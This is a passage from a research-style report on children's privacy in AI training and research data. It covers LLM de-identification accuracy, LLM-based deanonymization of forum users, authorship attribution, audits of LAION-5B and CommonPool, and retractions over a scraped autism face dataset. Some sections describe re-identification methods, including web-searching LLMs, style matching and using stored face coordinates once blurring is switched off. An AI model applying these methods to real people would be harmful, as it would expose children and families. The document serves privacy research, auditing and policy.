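| Gemini 3 Pro, basic | 88.7% | 76.0% | 0.818 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, mathematics warning | 86.9% | 73.5% | 0.796 |
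| Gemini 3 Pro, passage labels | 88.8% | 76.4% | 0.821 |
| GPT-5.2, basic | 75.9% | 70.7% | 0.732 |
| GPT-5.2, mathematics warning | 77.4% | 72.1% | 0.747 |
| GPT-5.2, passage labels | 80.0% | 72.0% | 0.758 |

With the basic instruction, the other three models scored 0.646 (GPT-4 Turbo), 0.710 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) and 0.807 (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

Most of the gain over Presidio that Zhou and colleagues report seems to have come from using a language model, rather than from the instructions that take account of mathematics, which they credit. Passage labels raised Gemini 3 Pro's F1 from 0.818 to 0.821, well within the margin of error, and the mathematics warning made two of the three models slightly worse.

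The language models mistook mathematics for identifiers far less often than Presidio did. Presidio wrongly marked 3,386 items as dates, while Gemini 3 Pro with passage labels wrongly marked 16. But no method found more than 78.1% of the identifiers overall, so a team that published these chats after a single pass by any of them would leave at least a fifth of the identifiers in place. Gemini found 81.5% in ordinary conversation but only 61.8% in mathematics-heavy passages. The true figures may be lower, because the answer key omits any identifier that both the platform and the checking model missed.

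### Essays, forum posts and longer lessons

Other tests have found much higher recall. In *De-Identifying Student Personally Identifying Information with GPT-4* (2024), Singhal, Zambrano and colleagues had GPT-4 remove identifiers from 3,505 forum posts from nine online university courses. Three people had first removed the identifiers by hand, with the third checking the work of the other two. GPT-4 found 95.8% of the identifiers, along with 45 identifying words that all three people had missed, about 2% of the total, but only about half of what it removed needed removing. It removed "Cyclops" from posts on the mythology course, and its precision on the poetry course was 15.8% because it removed the names of poets and artists.

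A 2025 follow-up by members of the same group tested GPT-4o and two open models and again found recall above 90%. The best precision was 57.9%, so newer models had barely reduced the problem of removing text that didn't identify anyone.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on labeled essays from another online course, which raised its recall from 77.8% to 95.9%. They then trained a second model to reject false alarms. This raised precision, but the model also rejected many real names.

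Presidio's recall varied with the probable origin of a student's name. It found 90.9% of names from the Americas but 76.5% of African names, so students with African names would be less well protected. The further-trained model found at least 97% of names in every group.

*Redact or Keep?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant of these tests because its text comes from school-age pupils. It uses transcripts of mathematics tutoring from two platforms, one with short question-and-answer sessions and one with long scheduled lessons. The system runs entirely on one powerful laptop. Two taggers and a set of rules first mark anything that might be an identifier, which produces many false alarms. A language model then reads each marked item with the lines around it and decides whether to remove it. For example, it can keep "Riemann" in "Riemann sums" but remove it when a pupil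 introduces herself as Maria Riemann.

| Text | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts (Singhal and colleagues) | GPT-4, instructions only | 52.6% | 95.8% |
| Course essays (Ji and colleagues) | Azure AI Language, a commercial service | 24.6% | 92.1% |
| Course essays | GPT-4o-mini, instructions only | 65.9% | 77.8% |
| Course essays | GPT-4o-mini, trained further | 60.4% | 95.9% |
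| Course essays | The same, plus a model that rejects false alarms | 88.9% | 80.2% |
| Long lessons (Zhang and colleagues) | Presidio | 29.9% | 90.6% |
| Long lessons | Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole transcript at once | 98.4% | 38.9% |
| Long lessons | Local taggers, then local language model | 95.2% | 97.7% |

The three studies count matches differently, so small gaps between their results mean little. Transcript length seems to explain much of the large gap between the last two rows. When Zhang and colleagues gave a small language model whole transcripts, it found 54% of the identifiers in those under 2,000 characters and 11% in those over 20,000. A chatbot asked to remove the names from a long transcript may return text that looks clean but still contains most of them.

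Software trained on one kind of writing can also miss identifiers in another. When Ji and colleagues ran the model they had trained on essays on chats between language teachers and students, its recall fell to 78.8%. Training it on ten of the chats raised recall to 99.0%.

*Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) is the largest release of tutoring transcripts so far, with 4,654 mathematics sessions from a charity that tutors middle and high school students from low-income families. It used two taggers to find identifiers and replaced them with realistic substitutes, and it reports 91.2% precision and 97.7% recall on 100 test transcripts. But the test transcripts averaged about 5,100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the published ones average 389, so they seem to be a different kind of session, and the reported figures may not apply to the published transcripts.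 Zhang and colleagues tested a similar pair of taggers on shorter sessions and found that recall held up, at 97.0%, but precision fell to 71.4%.

Even 97.7% recall can leave identifiers in many lessons, because recall counts mentions and a pupil's name recurs. The long lessons in Zhang and colleagues' test each had about 14 messages containing an identifier. If the software misses 2.3% of them at random, about 28% of these lessons (1 − 0.977¹⁴) still contain at least one. In practice, misses cluster. In one transcript, a smaller model missed 10 of 56 mentions of the same name.

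### Clinical notes about children

A doctor's note about a child usually names other people too. An invented one might read: "Tom, 4, here with his grandmother Jean. Sister Ella had chickenpox in March. Thornby nursery reports two seizures." Removing only "Tom" would do little to hide the child's identity. HIPAA's Safe Harbor list covers the identifiers of relatives and household members as well as the patient's. It includes towns and addresses but has no separate entry for schools.

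Hospitals commonly use both software and human readers to remove identifiers. For *An open natural language processing (NLP) framework for EHR-based clinical research*, researchers ran a de-identification program on 369 Covid patient notes from three American institutions, had people review the results, and then replaced the identifiers with synthetic text.

In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, language models given only written instructions produced no useful results when removing identifiers from French nurses' notes, so researchers had to train them on notes with the identifiers marked. The notes came from an adult emergency department in Bordeaux, so the study does not measure how often such software misses mentions of a sister or a nursery in children's notes. A children's hospital should be wary of choosing a tool by its published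 score, because *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* reports that most earlier studies trained and tested such software on notes from the same institution. The hospital could mark the identifiers in a few hundred of its own notes, run the tool on them, and count the misses separately for patients, relatives and schools.

### What remains when every name is gone

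Software that perfectly removed all 17 categories of identifier in MathEd-PII would still leave the words "quieter since the fire" at the end of the teacher's comment. Everyone in the village knows whose house burned down, and the local newspaper may have printed the family's name. The software would also miss mentions of a father in prison, a rare illness or a move from abroad in the middle of the school year. These details are indirect identifiers, and they are often the most private information in the text.

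A careful reader can replace identifying details with vaguer wording, such as "since a difficult time at home", but has to know which details are rare locally. Tutoring chats about fractions contain few such details, but essays, counselling transcripts and clinical notes are full of them, which is often why researchers want these texts.

Language models have made it cheaper to identify adults from details like these. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had openly linked their professional profiles. The researchers removed names, account names and links from a summary of each person's posts, then gave the summary to a language model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.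 The researchers also tested transcripts of interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The model named 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged 9 of the names correct, though they could not fully verify them.

These results apply only partly to young children. The forum users had written a lot, had careers described on other websites, and had not been trying to hide, which Lermen and colleagues say made them easier to find than most people. A seven-year-old has no professional profile. In the tutoring sessions that Kizilcec and colleagues published, the student's half of the conversation has a median length of 85 tokens, presumably nearly all about mathematics. Teenagers who post publicly under their own names are more like the adults in the experiment. For younger children, the relevant web pages are more likely to be a parent's posts, a school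 newsletter or a news report, and a longer text that mentions a fire could lead to any of them.

### Writing style

Someone with other writing by the same pupil could also compare styles to identify the author. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on posts from a large American university, Stanford's online courses and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For each post, software ranked thousands of possible authors by how closely their other posts resembled it. The score was 1 if the true author ranked first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and so on, and they compared the average score with what random ranking would give.

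| Posts | Possible authors | Original posts | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 6,231 | 70 times chance | 35 times chance |
| Stanford online courses | 10,626 | 200 times chance | 88 times chance |
| Stack Exchange | 5,702 | 124 times chance | 55 times chance |

These multiples are less alarming than they sound because the chance score is so low. Ranking 6,231 people at random gives an average score of about 0.0015, so 70 times chance is about 0.1. The right student can therefore have ranked first for at most about one in ten university posts. The limit for the other two sets is about one in five.

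To weaken the link, Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite each post in the style of similar posts by other students, keeping its content and structure. This roughly halved the scores, and software trained on the rewritten posts did almost as well on tasks such as detecting confusion. A matcher that relied on subject matter was hardly affected, because the rewrites kept the subject. The method does not remove names, which a team would have to do separately. It is also unsuitable for research on children's writing itself, since it replaces the spelling and phrasing the researchers want to study.

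None of the three sets came from schoolchildren. A few lines of chat probably contain too little style to identify one child among thousands, but a year of essays stored under the same code gives software far more text to compare.

### Sending the raw text away to be cleaned

Researchers who use a company's model to remove names must first send the company those names. Singhal and colleagues sent their forum posts to OpenAI, whose policy at the time allowed it to keep them for up to 30 days. Zhou and colleagues used a university gateway that does not store the text or allow it to be used for training. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini for comparison, and only under a formal data agreement. Such terms reduce the risk, but they depend on the company and the gateway keeping their promises, and few families will have known about the transfer when they consented.

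Removing identifiers from text before sharing it does not entirely solve the problem either. The platform behind MathEd-PII had a rule requiring this, but it missed 159 names, which went to the researchers.

The local system in *Redact or Keep?* beat the commercial model by a wide margin, so a team can keep its text in-house without giving up accuracy. However, Zhang and colleagues trained their system on 1,105 hand-marked transcripts, and without such training the same local language model found only 9% of the identifiers in long lessons. A small research group is unlikely to have that many marked transcripts, but ten chats were enough to adapt Ji and colleagues' model, which suggests that a group could start from someone else's trained software and mark a few of its own.

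## Audits of image collections scraped from the web

The teams described so far held the original pictures or text and could decide what to remove before sharing them. People who scrape billions of pictures from the web never look at most of them, so the only way to learn what a collection reveals about children is to audit it afterwards.

### Building LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022 so that researchers outside a few large companies could train image models. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) built it from Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2008. Their software extracted picture links that came with alt-text, a description that websites attach to a picture for screen readers and search engines. It then downloaded the pictures and dropped very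 small files and very short descriptions.

Schuhmann and colleagues used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, to score how well each caption fitted its picture. They removed pairs with English captions that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which cut about 50 billion pictures to just under 6 billion. They kept the links and captions and discarded the pictures.

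The filter would probably reject a caption such as "IMG_2031" and keep one such as "two boys painting a mural at preschool". It favours captions that describe the scene but does not remove children's names from them.

The datasheet published with *LAION-5B* states that the people pictured "were not notified". Its argument for consent is that Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. By this reasoning, Thornby Primary would have consented on Ella Marsh's behalf by not blocking crawlers. The datasheet also states, however, that people in a photograph might not have agreed to its upload. An ethics office at the University of Washington told the LAION-5B team that the project needed no review, because the data were public and the team did not deal with the people shown.

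### What Human Rights Watch found

In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported that LAION-5B contained links to 170 photographs of Brazilian children from at least ten states. In one, a two-year-old girl touches her newborn sister's fingers. The caption and the information embedded in the file included both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital.

Human Rights Watch's *Australia*, published in July 2024, identified a further 190 photographs of children, from every Australian state and territory. One caption gave the full names and ages of two boys, three and four years old, and the name of their preschool in Perth. Other photographs had the child's name in their web address. Some captions identified children as members of particular Indigenous peoples.

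Many of the photographs came from family blogs, schools or photographers families had hired, and Human Rights Watch could not find them through an online search. Some did not appear on the public versions of the websites they came from. These families and teenagers had not chosen a worldwide audience, and some had taken steps to limit who saw the images. For example, one image was a still from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted" to keep it out of YouTube's search results.

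Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* raised the count of children whose images were linked in LAION's dataset to 358 from Brazil and 362 from Australia. LAION confirmed the findings and removed the reported links. A 2023 study, announced in the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, also found known child abuse images among the dataset's links.

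### What a hand search can show

Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001% of the collection, or fewer than 5,850 links, though the Australian magazine Information Age puts the sample at 5,850. The review shows that identifiable children are in the collection but not how many, because Human Rights Watch almost certainly looked where it expected to find them. If the links had been a random selection, the 190 photographs it found would imply an absurd 190 million in the whole collection, about seven for every person in Australia. The same caution applies to a search described on the law and policy site Just Security, which found 41 children's photographs among 600 images.

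Data from Kireev and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many pictures in LAION-5B show children. In the Google collection they used, software found people in 42% of the pictures, and 16.9% of a random sample of those included a child, which suggests that children appear in about 7% of the collection. The same share of LAION-5B would be about 400 million pictures. But Kireev and colleagues counted drawings and statues as well as photographs, the two collections were filtered differently, and most of the children would be unnamed. The number of identifiable children in LAION-5B is at least 720 and could be in the millions.

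Software could check every picture, but it makes many mistakes. The best detector that Kireev and colleagues tested found 75.3% of the pictures that showed a child and wrongly flagged 8.2% of those that did not. On their test set, about a third of the flagged pictures would contain no child. *Neglected risks* (2025) proposes a system for detecting and removing children's images from scraped datasets, but any such system would have to be more accurate than that detector to clean a collection of billions of images.

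### Searching for one kind of picture

Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Image Datasets*, searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million pictures, for pregnancy ultrasound scans. They trained software on examples of such scans, ran it on the whole collection, removed duplicates and checked the remaining matches by eye, which left 833 pictures. Many were photographs of couples holding a scan, or baby shower invitations with a scan printed on them.

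Other software read the text in the pictures and looked for names, places, dates and phone numbers. It found at least one of these in 191 pictures (22.9%) and all four in 18. Invitations are the most revealing because they include the name of the person expecting a baby, the location of the event and whom to call.

The children in these scans entered a training dataset before they were born. Two members of the team checked 200 pictures by hand and found that the software had caught only 35% of the names, and that 62% of what it marked as names were correct. It marked 228 items as names in all, so the true number of names is probably closer to 400 (228 × 0.62 ÷ 0.35).

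### The CommonPool audit

The most thorough audit examined DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 collection of 12.8 billion image links with captions. Its compilers also used Common Crawl, and its contents overlap substantially with those of LAION-5B. Unlike LAION, they tried to protect the people shown by running software that finds faces. Their download program blurs those faces unless the user turns this off.

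For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, 0.1% of the collection, in April 2025. They searched the text, pictures, links and metadata separately.

Hong and colleagues searched the text with Presidio, the Microsoft tool that had made mistakes on schools' tutoring data. They ran it on the captions and on words that other software had read from the pictures. It marked about 1.3 million names in captions and 3.3 million in pictures, but many of these were wrong, so they used it only to find candidates, which they checked by hand. They confirmed 142 entries that linked a person's full name to their religion, race or sexual orientation. In one, the caption named a high school student at an LGBTQ event. The student had given the photograph to a news site for an article.

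The pictures showed credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates. They also showed CVs, some of which gave the birth dates of the applicants' children.

The links showed which websites the pictures came from. Hong and colleagues first checked 493 sites that Cloudflare, an internet company, classes as safe for children. The 12,698 entries from these sites were mostly toys and cartoons, and about a third came from a forum for radio-controlled models. They then examined a sample of 315 entries from 52 sites certified under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the US law on collecting data from children under 13. Of these entries, 14 showed a child's face and 14 gave a name. Some may be advertising pictures that a parent had approved, but the companies behind these sites have publicly committed to protecting children's data.

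Searching captions for words such as "child" was more productive, turning up children's passports and birth certificates, and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with the child's full name and illness in the caption. Such pictures often came from news articles and blogs, so a parent may well have agreed to that one publication. Caption searches also miss many pictures of children. When Kireev and colleagues had a language model look for children using captions alone, it found only 45.9% of them.

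The metadata included details that cameras had stored in the files. About 102,000 pictures had a location tag. Hong and colleagues re-examined 5,000 of these and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. That rate would mean about 29,000 such pictures in the full sample and 29 million in the whole collection. About 6% of the pictures with coordinates also contained a full name, often in the fields for the artist or camera owner. The name is usually the photographer's, but parents often take family pictures.

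### Faces that the blurring missed

Hong and colleagues tested CommonPool's face blurring by running a second face detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 of its pictures, chosen at random. Rekognition found faces in 1,445 pictures where CommonPool's detector had found none. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed real human faces in 854. The others were drawings or false detections. Of the 854 pictures, 155 appeared with a location, 52 appeared with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13.

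They estimated totals by scaling up the sample counts. The 854 pictures are 0.854% of the sample, and 0.854% of 12.8 billion is about 109 million. Because a different random sample would have given a slightly different count, they reported a range of 100 to 119 million, at 95% confidence. The table applies the same method and margins to the two counts of children, for which they gave no totals.

| Pictures counted | Found | Sample size | Estimate for all of CommonPool |
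|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces, none of them blurred | 854 | 100,000 | 100–119 million |
| Of these, clearly a child under 13 | 48 | 100,000 | About 4–8 million |
| CVs matched to a real person | 168 | 12.8 million | 136,000–200,000 |
| Entries from COPPA-certified sites | 315 | 12.8 million | 272,000–358,000 |
| Of these, a child's face | 14 | 12.8 million | About 5,000–23,000 |

The estimates for faces are probably too low, because Rekognition also misses some faces and Hong and colleagues left out pictures in which CommonPool's software had blurred one face and missed another. They found that the missed faces looked younger on average than the detected ones, although they warn that the software's age estimates are unreliable. However, most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20), which is too small for reliable face matching.

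CommonPool includes the coordinates of the faces that the software detected so that the download program can blur them. Anyone who switches off the blurring could use the same coordinates to extract the faces.

### The collectors' case

LAION argues that it publishes no photographs. Its *Questions, answered* describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet" and explains that anyone who wants the pictures must download them from the original websites. If LAION removes a link, the photograph stays online, where other crawlers can find it, so LAION told Human Rights Watch that children and their guardians should have the photographs taken down at the source. LAION also offers a form for removing entries that contain personal data, but it cannot recall old copies of the datasets.

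Deleting a photograph from a school's website protects the child from strangers who visit the site, and it also breaks the link in LAION's list. These audits were possible because LAION published that list. Human Rights Watch points out that outsiders cannot examine companies' private datasets. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), it is hard even to tell how far current image generators rely on LAION's data, because developers now disclose less about what they train on.

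A photograph that anyone can reach online is very different from one that someone has sorted, captioned and passed on for reuse. Suppose a school posts a photograph of a pupil, Ella, at its science day. A stranger could find it on the school website, but would have to know about the school and have a reason to look. In a scraped collection, the photograph is listed with its caption alongside billions of others, and users can search for it by text or by similar images. LAION released a search tool that did this, partly so that people could find their own pictures. Hong and colleagues note that the same tool could help someone gather information about another person. The tool's website has since closed, but its code is still available.

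Such a table removes what legal scholars call "practical obscurity", the protection people have when information about them is technically public but so scattered that few others ever find it. The two boys in Perth had this protection, since Human Rights Watch found no other information about them online.

Lohanimit and colleagues make a related argument using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. A couple who post a scan to announce a pregnancy expect friends and relatives, and perhaps some strangers, to see it. They do not expect it to become training material, so using it that way breaks the terms on which they shared it, even though the post was public. Many of the pictures in these collections went online years before such training was common,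 and the children had no say, so a collector cannot justify using them by arguing that everyone should know by now that companies train AI on public posts.

Taking a photograph down also leaves its caption and web address in the dataset. When Hong and colleagues ran the download program, 21.4% of the links failed, and 19% of those failures came from websites that refused access, but the table still held the captions and addresses. If Thornby Primary deleted Ella's picture, the caption would still name the school, and the address might still end in "Marsh_Ella_volcano.jpg". Copies downloaded earlier would remain too. Users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than two million times by the time of the audit.

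LAION and Human Rights Watch also disagree about whether a model can reproduce a child's photograph. LAION denies that models trained on its data can repeat personal data verbatim. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers extracted more than a thousand training pictures from several image generators, and others in which Stable Diffusion, trained on LAION data, produced near-copies. LAION's denial is therefore too broad, though the risk to any one photograph is probably small, because the extracted pictures are a tiny fraction of the billions used in training.

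Both sets of compilers advised against using their data in commercial products, but they released the lists under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use. LAION's data went into products with millions of users.

### Does "public" mean free to use?

LAION relies on copyright exceptions in EU and German law that let research organisations copy text and images for data mining. These exceptions may protect LAION against a photographer's complaint, but they do not settle whether it may process a child's personal data.

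The GDPR has no general exemption for public information, so an organisation needs a legal ground to use a recognisable photograph from the web. A scraper that has no consent would normally claim a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the person's rights and reasonable expectations. Hong and colleagues think that scraped collections would struggle to pass this test, because people who posted pictures years ago could not have expected this use. A research organisation could answer that open datasets serve the public and that it does not try to identify anyone, but captions that name children weaken this argument.

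The rules are stricter for data about health, religion and ethnic origin. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. This exception would be hard to apply to the hospital photograph or to the captions that name Indigenous children's peoples, because toddlers do not post such data themselves.

LAION also tells Europeans that a name in a caption is not personal data if the picture does not show the person. That is doubtful, because the GDPR lists a name as an example of an identifier. A caption such as "Volcano by Ella Marsh, Thornby Primary" gives the artist's name and school, even though the picture shows only a volcano.

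Collectors have more freedom under American law. California's privacy act applies mainly to larger businesses and exempts "publicly available" information, which includes information from widely distributed media and information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public. The exemption does not cover posts that the person restricted to a particular audience. Hong and colleagues argue that automatic scraping can never meet this standard, because the software cannot determine who posted a picture or for whom. Businesses would probably answer that the exemption covers news sites and open blogs. That is plausible for a celebrity's portrait, but much less so for a child's photograph that a school or hired photographer uploaded.

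Oregon requires consent to use the personal data of a child known to be under 13. Hong and colleagues conclude that a company cannot avoid this rule by scraping a child's details from a public page. But they also explain that Oregon's definition of personal data excludes publicly available information, so a company could argue that the rule does not apply to such a page. It could also say that it did not know its collection included the child, which would often be true if nobody had looked through the images. COPPA offers little help because it covers information that online services collect from children, not information about children such as a photograph on a parent's blog.

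Hong and colleagues want state legislatures to remove all children's data and any indiscriminately scraped data from the "publicly available" exemption, unless the collector can show that the person meant to allow unrestricted reuse. Their draft would put the burden of proof on the company instead of on a family that doesn't know its pictures are in a dataset. But its wording covers any large-scale automated collection, so it could also apply to search engines and web archives, and legislators would have to decide whether to exempt them.

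## What happened when datasets of children's photos were withdrawn

New rules on scraping would not affect children's pictures already in circulation. Two collections containing such pictures were withdrawn publicly enough for others to trace what happened next: a small set of children's faces labelled by autism status, and LAION-5B. The families in both had never enrolled in a study, so they had no consent to revoke and no laboratory to contact.

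### The autism face dataset

In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded photographs of children from websites about autism, added a comparison group from elsewhere on the internet, and uploaded them to Kaggle, a Google-owned site where people share data for machine learning. The collection had more than 2,900 faces, half labelled autistic, according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*. Nobody had checked the diagnoses, and there is no record that any parent agreed.

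The labels make these pictures more sensitive than most scraped photographs. A parent who posted a picture in an autism group told that group about a child's diagnosis. The dataset gives both the picture and the diagnosis to anyone who downloads it. If a label is wrong, a classmate who recognises the face may believe something false about that child's health.

When a Kaggle user objected, Piosenka replied that he had broken no privacy restrictions because all the images were public. He added, "how can one be more ethical than to try to foster early detection". His first argument is close to LAION's and has the same weakness. Gail Alvares of the Kids Research Institute Australia told The Transmitter that putting a picture online does not necessarily mean consenting to its use in research.

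The second argument works only if the photographs can help detect autism. Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor at Oxford, pointed out that nobody can confirm the diagnoses without identifying each child. Making the dataset scientifically sound would therefore require re-identifying everyone in it. The two halves of the dataset also came from different kinds of website, so software that sorts them correctly may have learned to recognise the websites' styles of photograph. Alvares considers the link between facial features and autism a valid research question, but thinks studying it requires images given with consent and diagnoses confirmed by clinicians.

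Other researchers knew about these problems early on. In 2021, *Deep Learning Approach for Screening Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children* warned that the pictures came from autism Facebook groups and similar sources, and that about 89% of the children were white. Its own results came from children diagnosed by clinicians.

Kaggle then removed the dataset for violating its terms of service, according to a May 2022 comment by Piosenka. He put the files on Google Drive and shared the link in Kaggle comments, and other users uploaded copies to Kaggle. Smut Clyde, a pseudonymous critic of scientific publishing, wrote in a hostile blog post, *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!*, that one copy had grown to 3,374 images. Journals kept publishing papers based on the photographs in 2023, 2024 and 2025, though some of the researchers may have downloaded them before Kaggle removed the dataset.

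A major publisher first acted against the photographs themselves more than three years after Kaggle's removal. In autumn 2025 Springer Nature was investigating two suspicious papers that had both used the autism photographs. One contained garbled technical phrases, which can be a sign of machine-written text. The publisher's research integrity team searched its other publications, found 38 that relied on some version of the dataset, and began retracting them in November. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications from all publishers that cited a version. After its reporter contacted Piosenka and Google, the Kaggle copies disappeared, and so did the comments linking to the Google Drive files.

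### How a paper came to call the faces "de-identified"

Rezaee, Javanmardi and Heydari (2025), in *A deep learning framework for classifying autism spectrum disorder*, trained software to label a child autistic or not from a single photograph. They used 2,940 images from Kaggle and reported 96.85% accuracy. The journal accepted their article in October, before Springer Nature's retractions began, and published it on 4 December 2025, less than three weeks after the first ones.

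Rezaee and colleagues call the dataset "de-identified", write "Not applicable" under consent to participate, and reproduce several of the children's faces as examples. Yet they acknowledge that, according to earlier papers, many of the images came from autism websites and Facebook pages.

The photographs may have had no names attached, but they were not de-identified, because a clear face is a direct identifier. To focus the software on facial features, the team cropped each picture to the eyes, nose and mouth, which removed indirect identifiers in the background but kept the face.

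"Not applicable" is a fair answer if the question is only whether the team recruited anyone, but it doesn't show whether anyone had ever asked the children's families. A reader who saw both entries would reasonably assume that somebody had dealt with privacy earlier. To protect future users, Rezaee and colleagues recommend processing pictures on the device, blurring faces and getting a guardian's explicit consent before any clinic or school uses the software. The children whose faces trained it got none of these protections. The article carried no retraction notice in April 2026.

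### What the publishers did

According to *Retraction* (2025), PLOS One republished on 16 December 2025 a paper that used the photographs to diagnose autism, with the children's faces removed. It took the paper off its website a week later and retracted it on 26 December. The journal also stopped offering the contents under a Creative Commons licence. The licence had appeared to let readers copy and share the article, including its pictures, but it probably never covered other families' photographs. Four of the six researchers disagreed with the retraction, and the other two did not respond directly or could not be reached.

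PLOS One retracted a second paper, on recognising emotions in autistic children, the same day. In *Retraction* (2025), the editors report that its researchers had used the Kaggle data in good faith, following what they considered standard practice in AI and computer science. That is believable, given how many others did the same, and it suggests that researchers in the field customarily checked only whether a dataset could be downloaded. Tim Kersjes, Springer Nature's head of research integrity, similarly said in Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026) that awareness of ethics and privacy may differ between computer science and psychiatry or paediatrics. He added that editors and reviewers, not automatic filters, have to catch such a dataset.

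Other publishers took longer. In January, JMIR issued an *Expression of Concern* (2026), a public warning about an article under investigation. In March, Elsevier issued a *Removal notice* (2026) for a paper by Bidwe, Mishra and colleagues, partly because the paper had reprinted some of the images without evidence of consent. A month later, Elsevier left another paper online with only an expression of concern, although its complaint about the dataset was worded almost identically.

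In May the publisher Frontiers retracted two papers. The researchers who wrote the first, on classifying autistic children's faces, disagreed with the retraction (*Retraction*, 2026, *Frontiers in Psychology*). The researchers who wrote the second, on robot-assisted therapy, agreed (*Retraction*, 2026, *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*), and the publisher removed potentially identifiable data from the paper.

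Wiley cited "significant privacy issues" as well as unreliable science in its retraction notice of 17 August (*RETRACTION*, 2026), and it redacted the children's images. MDPI retracted a paper by Alam, Rashid and colleagues (*RETRACTED*, 2026) in August. In October it retracted two more from its journal *Brain Sciences*, one by Mujeeb Rahman and Subashini (*RETRACTED*, 2026) and one by Akter, Ali and colleagues (*RETRACTED*, 2026).

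| Publisher | Known action | Date | The children's faces in the articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | 38 retractions, all but one with the work removed | From November 2025 | Gone with the removed works |
| PLOS | Two papers retracted and removed | December 2025 | Gone with the papers |
| JMIR | One expression of concern | January 2026 | Article stays online |
| IEEE | Expressions of concern on 25 articles | By March 2026 | Articles stay online |
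| Elsevier | One paper removed, one expression of concern | March and April 2026 | Gone from the removed paper |
| Frontiers | Two retractions | May 2026 | Identifiable data removed from one paper |
| Wiley | One retraction over the photographs | August 2026 | Redacted |
| MDPI | Three retractions | August and October 2026 | Not stated |

In 2023, Wiley had also retracted two papers that used the dataset, but as part of an unrelated investigation. *Retracted* (2023), a notice from its Hindawi imprint about a paper on detecting autism from facial features, lists signs of a manipulated publishing process and does not mention the children. A retraction for that reason does not warn other researchers about the photographs.

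A retracted article normally stays online, along with any faces in it, with a notice warning readers not to rely on it. Removing the article helps protect the people pictured. According to *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* in Becker's Behavioral Health, Springer Nature removed its articles entirely because of the sensitive data. Readers can still see the title, the researchers' names and the reason for the retraction, which seems the right balance when an article reproduces children's faces. But removal does not affect the dataset or copies of the article that people have saved.

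Medical Brief reported that dozens of papers from other publishers still had no notice in March 2026. New papers were also appearing. In *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health*, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained autism software on 2,936 photographs from Kaggle, 1,468 in each group. The photographs evidently came from another copy of the withdrawn dataset. The researchers report accessing this copy in January 2026, weeks after the earlier ones had disappeared from the site. Frontiers published their paper on 15 June, six weeks after its first retraction over such a dataset. Kaur and colleagues list the missing information on age and ethnicity as a limitation because it could make the software less accurate for some children.

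### Cleaning LAION-5B

LAION-5B was easier to withdraw because it had one owner, who wanted to repair it. On 19 December 2023, the day the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to child sexual abuse images, LAION took it offline and urged users to delete or clean their copies. LAION complains, reasonably, that it learned of the findings only the day before, from Bloomberg. An earlier warning would have let it act before the news drew attention to the links.

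A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) explains that its staff compared hashes without looking at any suspected picture. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file or a web address, and identical files have the same hash. LAION had computed hashes for the pictures in early 2023 to guard against tampering, and child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for abuse images they have found.

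| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| David Thiel, Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

The three counts add up to 2,861, so 625 of the matches were repeats. LAION removed all 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported as live, and thinks most of the others were already dead. LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to such material known to its partners. It says this refutes claims that the dataset held many thousands.

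LAION's conclusion goes too far. The method can find only exact copies of images already reported by July 2024, because resizing or recompressing a picture changes its hash. The total is an upper limit for matches with those lists, but the dataset could contain an unknown number of images that nobody had listed. LAION also removed about 65 million entries that an automatic filter had scored as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious words, which would catch some unlisted images.

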